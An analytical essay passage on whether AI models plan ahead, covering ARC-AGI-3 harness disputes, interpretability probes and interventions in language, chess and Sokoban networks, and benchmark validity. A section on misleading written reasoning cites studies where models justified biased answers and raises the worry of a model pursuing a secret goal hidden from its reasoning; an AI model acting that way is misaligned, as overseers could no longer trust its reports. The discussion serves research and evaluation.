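It isn't clear which set of games is easier. ARC Prize originally described the private games as harder, and Sol's two official scores fit that description, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

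OpenAI reported the two settings only in combination, so its figures don't show how much each contributed. It also had an interest in the outcome. Still, the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, and the settings raised its model's score from far below that to somewhat below it.

### General settings and custom-made help

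ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons between models are fair. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use, but he rejects harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge about its format.

Retained reasoning and compaction are allowed under this distinction. Chollet acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

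Using the same set-up for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface.

ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

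### Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The table lists the score and cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
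| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The score varies by 45 points across effort levels with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. This pattern would be well explained by the model losing its reasoning between moves under the Standard harness. It would then have to rebuild its understanding on every move, and more effort would let it rebuild more. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning can add to it, so even a little reasoning on each move accumulates.

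But the scores with the Provider Adapter are also so close to 100% that they have little room to differ. Effort might matter again on harder games. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so the differences within that column may be due to chance, and 99.9% is the best of six results.

Oddly, the bottom two rows show that Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort under the Standard harness. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves, while a model on low effort may think briefly in private and lose the result. The bottom row also suggests that lost private reasoning isn't the whole problem. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to retain, the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from something else, perhaps a fuller record of the game.

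Astra probably left many games unfinished with the Standard harness, although under ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring, its 62.7% could in principle mean that it finished every level with only 26% more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize reports 167 cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, that is 167 out of 480. Astra finished nearly everything with the Provider Adapter, so most of the other cases must be games it didn't finish with the Standard harness. In the 167 shared cases, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

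Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. She also criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the two models used different harnesses.

That criticism is right, but her title goes too far, because the model and the harness both contributed a great deal to the scores. With the Standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. In OpenAI's own test, Sol also ran with retained reasoning and compaction, and it scored 38.3% on the public games. Even allowing for the different games, the same kind of memory did not bring Sol close to Astra's score.

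### Harnesses that let the model write code

The Provider Adapter returns the model's own earlier work to it, while other harnesses add abilities. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses and let them see only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search and process the record of its past moves.

ARC Prize then tested the harness on public games the team had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses on seen games doesn't transfer to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise describes the game where the harness worked as "known".

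The example doesn't support that conclusion, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the team had seen. The harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, which most human testers couldn't finish either. Two games are too few to show how often the harness helps on unfamiliar games.

In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same Duke researchers later built a simpler harness and measured what each part contributed. The harness writes every picture, move and result to a log. A log can exceed 320,000 lines, far more than a model can read at once, so the model writes code to search it, for example to find every move after which the score changed.

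They compared this with an agent that had the same coding tools and could save its own notes, but had no log. On the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, the log added 18 percentage points on average across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5's results show where the gain came from:

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All coding tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
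| Log and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all coding tools | 41.2% |

A complete record that the model could only read improved its score no more than coding tools without a record. Most of the gain came from having both, so it can't be divided neatly between memory and tools.

In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator of the game and then a *breadth-first search*, a program that checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. The search found routes of more than 50 actions. With the log, the model scored 100% on this game in all five runs, up from an average of 34.2% without it.

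Memory also seems to matter more as an agent's history gets longer. Fox and colleagues tested agents on NetHack, a dungeon game that can take over 10,000 actions and ends for good when the player dies. The score estimates the chance that a person who had got equally far would win. Each agent played five games in the same dungeon. Having a log gave only a modest advantage in the first game. Over all five games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with a log of the earlier games and 13.5% without one.

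The highest PRO-LONG score on ARC-AGI-3, 97.4%, should be read with some caution. Fable 5 achieved it with up to 2,000 actions per game, and it counts the better result where the researchers ran a game twice. The score for single attempts was 94.6%. Counting the best run makes a larger difference for weaker models. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% per run but reached 60.1% when the researchers took its best of five runs on each game.

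Fable 5's result weakens the earlier example of bp35. Perfect scores on the other 24 games would give a total of only 96%, so the model must have scored at least 35% on bp35. But Fable 5 is newer than Opus 4.6, and by then the researchers could see all the public games.

PRO-LONG's prompt also tells the model that a higher score means it has cleared a level and that most games limit the number of steps. It suggests looking for connected shapes that might be the player, walls or goals. This help is modest, but it is knowledge of the benchmark's format, which Chollet's criterion excludes.

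ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, and Astra wrote a set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, one for the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

Astra works out the rules and the goal and expresses them as code, and when such a program searches for a route, the program does the looking ahead. As with the heuristics that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for competition problems, this is good evidence that the model understood the problem but weaker evidence that it can search for long plans unaided. Still, nobody gave Astra a planner, and it wrote one because the game required it. Whether the model or its program does the searching hardly matters to someone deciding what work to give the whole system.

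### Which test is fair

ARC Prize's main argument for testing a bare model is that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. If people work out a strategy for the games and write it into the software, the score rises even though the model is no better at anything else. Chollet adds that a truly general system shouldn't need such guidance, since ordinary people manage without it. ARC Prize also expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first applied to a language model and developers later built into reasoning models.

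This argument is strong against custom-made strategies but weak against retained reasoning, which only gives the model back its own thoughts and adds no human knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's remaining reasons for the Standard harness are comparability and its view that a future general system should be able to cope with these conditions.

OpenAI argues that no score measures a model alone, because a harness that deletes old messages reflects a choice about memory as much as one that summarises them. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a test that removes it is weak evidence of how they will perform for customers. But outsiders can't see what the Provider Adapter carries forward, because OpenAI keeps Astra's reasoning hidden. Even the Standard harness can't guarantee that a model is tested without tools, since *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a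 company could use its own tools behind the interface without ARC Prize knowing.

ARC Prize's testing policy is that people and AI systems should take the test in the same way, with neither given extra information or strategy. The human testers had their ordinary memory but no code or scratch pad.

| Test-taker | What carries over between moves | Can write programs | Question the score answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
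| Human tester | Ordinary memory | No | How well do people play on first contact? |
| Model, Standard harness | The notes it chooses to keep | No | How well does it play if it must write down whatever it will need? |
| Model, Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with older parts summarised | No | How well does it play with the memory its developer designed for it? |
| Model, PRO-LONG | A complete log and its own files | Yes | How well can the model and its tools play together? |

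The Provider Adapter score is probably the best of these for judging whether a model can plan. The adapter keeps a plan available long enough for the model to follow it, and ARC Prize supplies no program to do the searching. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% then mostly measures what Astra loses when it has to rely on its notes. That loss could still matter on a project lasting months, where even the best summary leaves things out and a system has to judge what it will need later.

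None of the AI conditions exactly matches the human one. The Standard harness lets a model keep written notes, which people could not do, but removes its memory of why it made its last move. A comparable test for people would bring in a new player after every move and give them only part of the record and the previous players' notes. Human scores would presumably fall under that rule too, but ARC Prize's testers each played their own game from start to finish.

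## What a model's internals and notes show about planning

A score can't show how a model reached its answers, so some researchers look inside the model while it works. They count it as planning only if it represents something in the future, such as a later move or the last word of a line, and that representation affects what it does now.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give two conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that the planned word fits. The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" could meet only the first condition. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" next even without that representation.

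### Reading activations and changing them

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer into an output. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers, such as which way a game-playing network will push a box. The simplest kind has a set of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. If the activations are (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights for "left" are (1, 0, 2), the total for "left" is 2×1 + (−1)×0 + 0.5×2 = 3.

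A probe that predicts well is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later numbers, although writing them takes no planning. A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, or compute the answer itself from activations that only pass on the input. To check for this last problem, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and compare the results.

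An *intervention* changes some activations while the network is running, to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers can set an activation to zero, replace it with its value from a run on a different input (*activation patching*), or add a chosen vector to the activations (*steering*). The vector can be a probe's weights. For example, adding (1, 0, 2) to the activations above gives (3, −1, 2.5), which raises the total for "left" from 3 to 8. If the network then pushes the box left, the information the probe reads was probably guiding its behaviour. A large change can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to planning, so interventions need comparisons with random changes too.

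*Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls information "planning-compatible" if a probe can find it, and uses the term "planning site" only where patching shows that the information affects the output.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model selected the rhyme before writing the second line or only near its end, the researchers trained a second network that represents the model's activations as *features*, many of which are active for one recognisable concept.

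Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line's seven words. The "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like", which begins a comparison that can end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a lead-in that suited "habit" instead. Changing these features anywhere in the poem other than the line break had no effect.

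The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Without an injection, the model followed a first line about moonlight with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The whole line changed to suit the new ending, so this case meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

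The planning horizon in the carrot poem is seven words. The experiments show that the model had candidates for the last word, but not that it had chosen the six before it. This is closer to choosing a goal than to having a complete plan. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the plan. They say the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

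### Smaller models seldom write towards a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their first test, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" had to choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest two always wrote "a". Switching off the "accountant" features made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, strengthening such features fivefold made the correct "an" much more likely. This is good evidence of planning, though only one word beyond the next.

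The results for couplets were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers steered it at the end of the first line towards a different sound, it rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second lines the model had written with and without steering, then had the steered model finish both. If the model had planned the steered line around the new rhyme, it should have finished that line with the rhyme more often than the other line. It produced the rhyme about equally often for both.

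These models seem to write most of a couplet's second line before they look back to the first line for the rhyme sound. In a small minority of couplets, though, the larger models prepared a short phrase in advance, such as "in the night".

Other work finds signs of planning in more models but doesn't settle how far ahead they plan. *What's the Plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits that resemble Haiku's. It also reports, using much simpler techniques, that steering can change the rhymes and answers of many models. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well the activations of a Llama and a Qwen model predicted their later outputs in a list of random samples. The predictions got drastically worse for outputs further ahead. They improved as the list grew, but this may not be evidence of planning, since a list that has settled into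 a pattern, like 0, 2, 4, 6, is easy to predict.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because when a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway and the model continues from there. Developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 largely by trial and error, which requires a model to continue from its own mistakes. The negative results for couplets may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

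### Two half-moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which chooses a move after processing the board once. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only to a player who has seen the rook's move, which comes two half-moves later. (A half-move is one player's turn.)

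The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that the network ranked a different move first. They then copied the network's activations on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at a time.

In the puzzle above, h4 is the square where the third half-move lands. Across puzzles, patching the third half-move's square in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Patching the altered square or the first move's destination also had large effects, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. The network was therefore using information about a later move to choose the present one.

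Jenner and colleagues also found that a single number, among about 1.5 million similar ones, carries this information from the later move's square to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero cut the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. A probe identified with 92% accuracy where the third half-move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

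The puzzles were unusually hard, and the network had solved all of them, so the results show that it can look ahead but not how often it does. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it considers several lines, and that it can process board states up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position.

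A wrong move doesn't prove that the network failed to look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these tests on puzzles where the network seemed to find a correct solution and then lose it, and argues that learned habits can override look-ahead.

### Routes for boxes in Sokoban

The longest internal plans in these studies were found in small networks that play Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined one trained by trial and error to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It had no built-in planner or simulator of the game. The researchers counted its behaviour as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

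They trained probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Probes given a small patch of activations scored 0.92 to 0.94 for each direction, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Probes given the same patch of the board scored about 0.4. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.

The network's plan seems to be more like a map marked with arrows than a stored list of its next moves. Probes of its internals predicted its actions one to ten steps ahead only a little better than probes given only the board.

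For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 where a box could take a short or a long route to its target. They changed the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. When they changed the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts. The routes the probes found therefore guided the network's behaviour.

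In another set of levels, the player could push a box onto a nearby target, a tempting move that would block the corridor to another box. The network needed more time before its first move when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half the levels with two-square corridors immediately, but had to wait three extra steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. This is consistent with the network working backwards from the far box and detecting the blockage only when it reaches the entrance.

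Bush and colleagues do not give a single figure for how many steps ahead their network plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that a probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy.

The evidence that the network acts on such a distant plan is weaker. On hard levels, changing the represented direction of a box changed its actual move as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 83% when a test counted as a success if any one of the three other directions worked. These interventions changed the activations for the square where the box stood, so they tested its next move, not one 50 steps away. In their own experiments, Bush and colleagues reapplied their main intervention at every step.

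The same study shows why probe results need to be tested with interventions. A probe for the player's own direction scored 72% on prediction, but changing the activations it read altered the player's moves as intended in only 7% of cases.

It is less clear whether the network compares several routes before choosing one. Bush and colleagues saw the network abandon a route after they blocked that route with a new wall, and they think it evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no values attached to competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route fails, the network removes the last few steps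 so that another route can form, which is a simple kind of backtracking.

The player also sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box. The network's represented plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, even though they look like a failure to plan. When the researchers made the network wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Under an action count like the one in ARC-AGI-3, these moves would be wasted, although they give the network time to plan.

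### Plans in Astra's notes

Outside researchers have no access to GPT-6 Astra's activations, but they can read the notes it keeps when it plays ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. ARC Prize published several examples from two games:

| Astra's note | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The player's position, load and direction |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click for each operation |
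| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Three changes to make, in order |

The numbers 8 and 10 in the last note stand for coloured parts of a mechanism. Astra invented this shorthand during play. ARC Prize has seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

The last note is a plan in the strict sense. It has only three steps, though each may take several clicks. Such a note is more direct evidence of planning than a finished level, because a reader can compare it with the moves that follow. But ARC Prize chose the examples, and it didn't report in its post how often Astra followed its notes or how long the written plans became. Researchers could also test the notes the way they test activations, by changing the order of the steps and checking whether the moves change to match.

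Astra scored best with the other harness, which passes on a reasoning state that ARC Prize's testers can't read, so the runs that look most like excellent planning are the hardest to inspect.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

A model's written reasoning may still differ from the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers propose that a model learns to describe addition from explanations in its training text and learns to add by a separate process.

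That description came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can mislead too. *What's the Plan?* cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. It also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found the same problem in newer reasoning models.

*What's the Plan?* treats this as a sign of hidden planning, arguing that the model must have been considering the suggested answer before it wrote the justification. This is inconclusive because the suggestion was in the input, and the model could refer back to it at every word. Either way, someone reading the reasoning would not learn why the model gave that answer. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with strong hidden planning could pursue a secret goal that its reasoning doesn't reveal, though they saw little complex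 planning in Qwen-3.

Written reasoning is stronger evidence of how a model solved a problem when the problem is long. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, writing out their reasoning let models add up far longer lists in one answer, so the text must have helped, probably by storing intermediate results. A model that can add two numbers internally can give any account of how it did so, but the account is more constrained when later steps depend on what the model has written. A long reasoning trace is therefore fairly good evidence of the steps a model worked through, but weaker evidence of why it preferred one route to another.

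### From a few steps to hundreds

| System | What it represents in advance | How far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | The noun after "a" or "an" | The word after next |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A rhyming word | Seven words |
| Leela's network | Its own next move after the opponent's reply | Two half-moves, or up to seven moves in Cruz's study |
| Sokoban networks | The routes of boxes | Up to 50 steps, though the interventions tested shorter effects |

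The interventions described here have shown a language model preparing for something only about one line of verse away, while GPT-5's longest lift plan, mentioned earlier, had 1,729 steps. The units differ, so these distances can't be compared exactly.

The benchmark results can still be correct despite this gap, because the experiments on language models used small or older systems that answered without written reasoning. A reasoning model can write a long plan a little at a time without ever representing all of it internally. Many long plans, including those for the lift, also need little foresight. So a valid plan of 1,729 steps isn't evidence that the model looked 1,729 steps ahead.

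The Sokoban results show that a network can learn to represent a fairly long plan without anyone building in a planner. But those networks are tiny, play only one game, and store information about each square of the board in a matching position inside the network, so researchers knew where to look. A language model may represent a plan in a form no one has thought to probe for, so not finding long plans inside language models is only weak evidence that they have none.

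The five-block deadlock described earlier would be a good test case because the best first move depends on later moves. Researchers could train a probe to predict a later move from an open reasoning model's activations just before it writes its first action. They could then alter the activations that represent the later move and see whether the first action changed. If the model works out its plan in written reasoning, they could edit the later move in that text instead.

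## How far a score predicts long-term planning elsewhere

Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can run a six-month project has to infer this from scores on shorter, tidier tasks. The inference is stronger if planning tests agree with one another, measure something that other tests miss, and predict what systems do later.

### Whether the tests agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, checked how similarly 17 benchmarks rank the same models. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other:

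correlation = 1 − 6D ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the ranks of four models differ by one place, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category (two coding tests, for example) and 0.68 across categories. (Epoch's methodology notes swap the last two figures and count 15 benchmarks.) A maths test therefore predicts the ranking on a coding test almost as well as another coding test does.

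Much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose five older and five newer models take two tests, and every newer model beats every older one on both, but the two rankings are unrelated within each group. The correlation across all ten models would still average about 0.76, slightly above Epoch's median.

Epoch AI warns about this effect and gives METR's time horizons as an example, since they cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Researchers would need many models of about the same age to find out whether two planning tests measure the same planning ability.

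### Whether planning tests measure anything of their own

Epoch also combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The index has no separate score for planning, so a model that planned unusually well for its general level would just do better on planning tests than the index predicts.

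Such gaps seem to be small. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index predicts actual scores very well. It also describes a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and all the weights Epoch lists for it are positive, so it looks like general capability.

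A weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance, is higher for models that do well at simulated office work, operating a computer, or building factories in the game Factorio, and lower for models that do well on vision and very hard maths. This could be a sign of a separate ability, since the office and factory tests probably need more planning than most benchmarks. But the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness" because it thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's training priorities.

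No ARC-AGI or PDDL test is among the heaviest weights that Epoch lists for either component. Whether these tests add anything to a general score therefore remains open, but the calculation that would answer it is simple. Suppose scores on a planning test correlate at 0.73 with success on long projects, and each of the two correlates at 0.85 with general capability. Among models of equal general capability, the remaining correlation is

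(0.73 − 0.85²) ÷ (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.03

Anyone who already knew a model's general score would learn almost nothing from the planning test. If the two correlations with general capability were 0.6 instead of 0.85, the correlation left after controlling for it would be 0.58, and the planning test would be well worth running.

How far a score predicts long-term planning also depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Existing scores would look much the same in both worlds. But progress on unfamiliar games should carry over to long projects in the deep world, while in the contingent world developers would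 have to train models for long projects as well.

Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. The two separate planning abilities that Huang and colleagues found in small models are also evidence for it. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training, and checking whether the results follow general capability. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games come close to such a test, although outsiders don't know how many similar games developers have used in training.

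### How benchmarks define the ability they measure

Tests can agree with each other and still measure something other than what their makers intended. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

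| What the papers included | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence that the test measures what it should | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. This figure is approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

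Planning tests in PDDL are well defined but less realistic. ARC-AGI-3 is less clearly defined because it combines four named abilities in one score, whereas Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. METR's time horizon is precisely defined, but the definition doesn't refer to how far ahead a model plans.

### Whether ARC-AGI signalled reasoning models and coding agents

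ARC Prize claims that its first two benchmarks have predictive power. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to show precisely when frontier models began to reason about unfamiliar problems. The paper says progress on ARC-AGI-2 then tracked the improvement that made coding agents commercially successful in 2025.

The first claim has some support. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low while developers made language models vastly larger, then rose sharply with OpenAI's reasoning models. As of March 2026, models that answer without reasoning still scored poorly on the test. If scores had risen steadily with model size, they would not have shown that reasoning models were different.

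But OpenAI's o1-preview made a similar jump on Mystery Blocksworld in the autumn of 2024, before the o3 preview scored highly on ARC-AGI-1 in December. Both tests showed the jump only once the new models existed, so neither test forecast it.

The link to coding agents is weaker. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose in the same year that coding agents became more useful, but scores on many other tests rose too. To make a forecast, someone would have had to say in advance what a given ARC-AGI-2 score meant for coding, and one correct forecast would still be weak evidence.

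The same paper offers another explanation for why both improved. It argues that reasoning models can automate work in a field if they know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Code can be run against tests, and a proposed ARC rule can be checked against the example grids. A developer can have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, verify the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both benchmarks, deliberately or not. If so, puzzle scores and coding ability rose together because the same kind of training suits both, and the scores would be a poor guide to work that can't be checked exactly.

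### Six days on a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to write a publishable paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

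The agents did all the engineering, from surveying the literature and repairing crashing machines to running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, for badly chosen data and conclusions that did not follow from the experiments.

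The logs show where the projects went wrong:

| Part of the project | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| Exploring ideas | One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five |
| Changing course | The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that none would work |
| Using feedback | An AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats |
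| Using the budget | Both left more than half of the money for model use unspent |
| Following instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit |

These are mostly failures to revise a plan or to stick to one. The agents could work out the steps for running an experiment, but didn't go back and choose a better experiment. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to revise their plans, but they can see whether a level has ended. A review that calls a paper weak gives much less guidance about what to do next, even when it arrives within the hour.

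Kirgis and colleagues reran the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failings. This agent mismanaged its budget differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so a high score there did not predict success on this project. Its official 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been a better guide, but one model's work on one question can't show which benchmark is the better predictor. The experiments did not include GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how a model that excels at ARC-AGI-3 would do.

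The evidence has other limits. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. A software fault wiped part of their working context 19 times across the two main runs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected the design. Still, the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the graders. Another AI review tool, however, recommended accepting early versions.

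People who have watched agents fail can also underestimate them. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but the agents got past every technical obstacle except one.

### How often people step in

OpenAI has data on many more tasks, though it comes from the company's own staff. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Early in the same period, METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures cover different models, and the working conditions also differ, because METR's agents work alone on tasks with fixed instructions, while a researcher at OpenAI can watch an agent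 and correct it halfway through.

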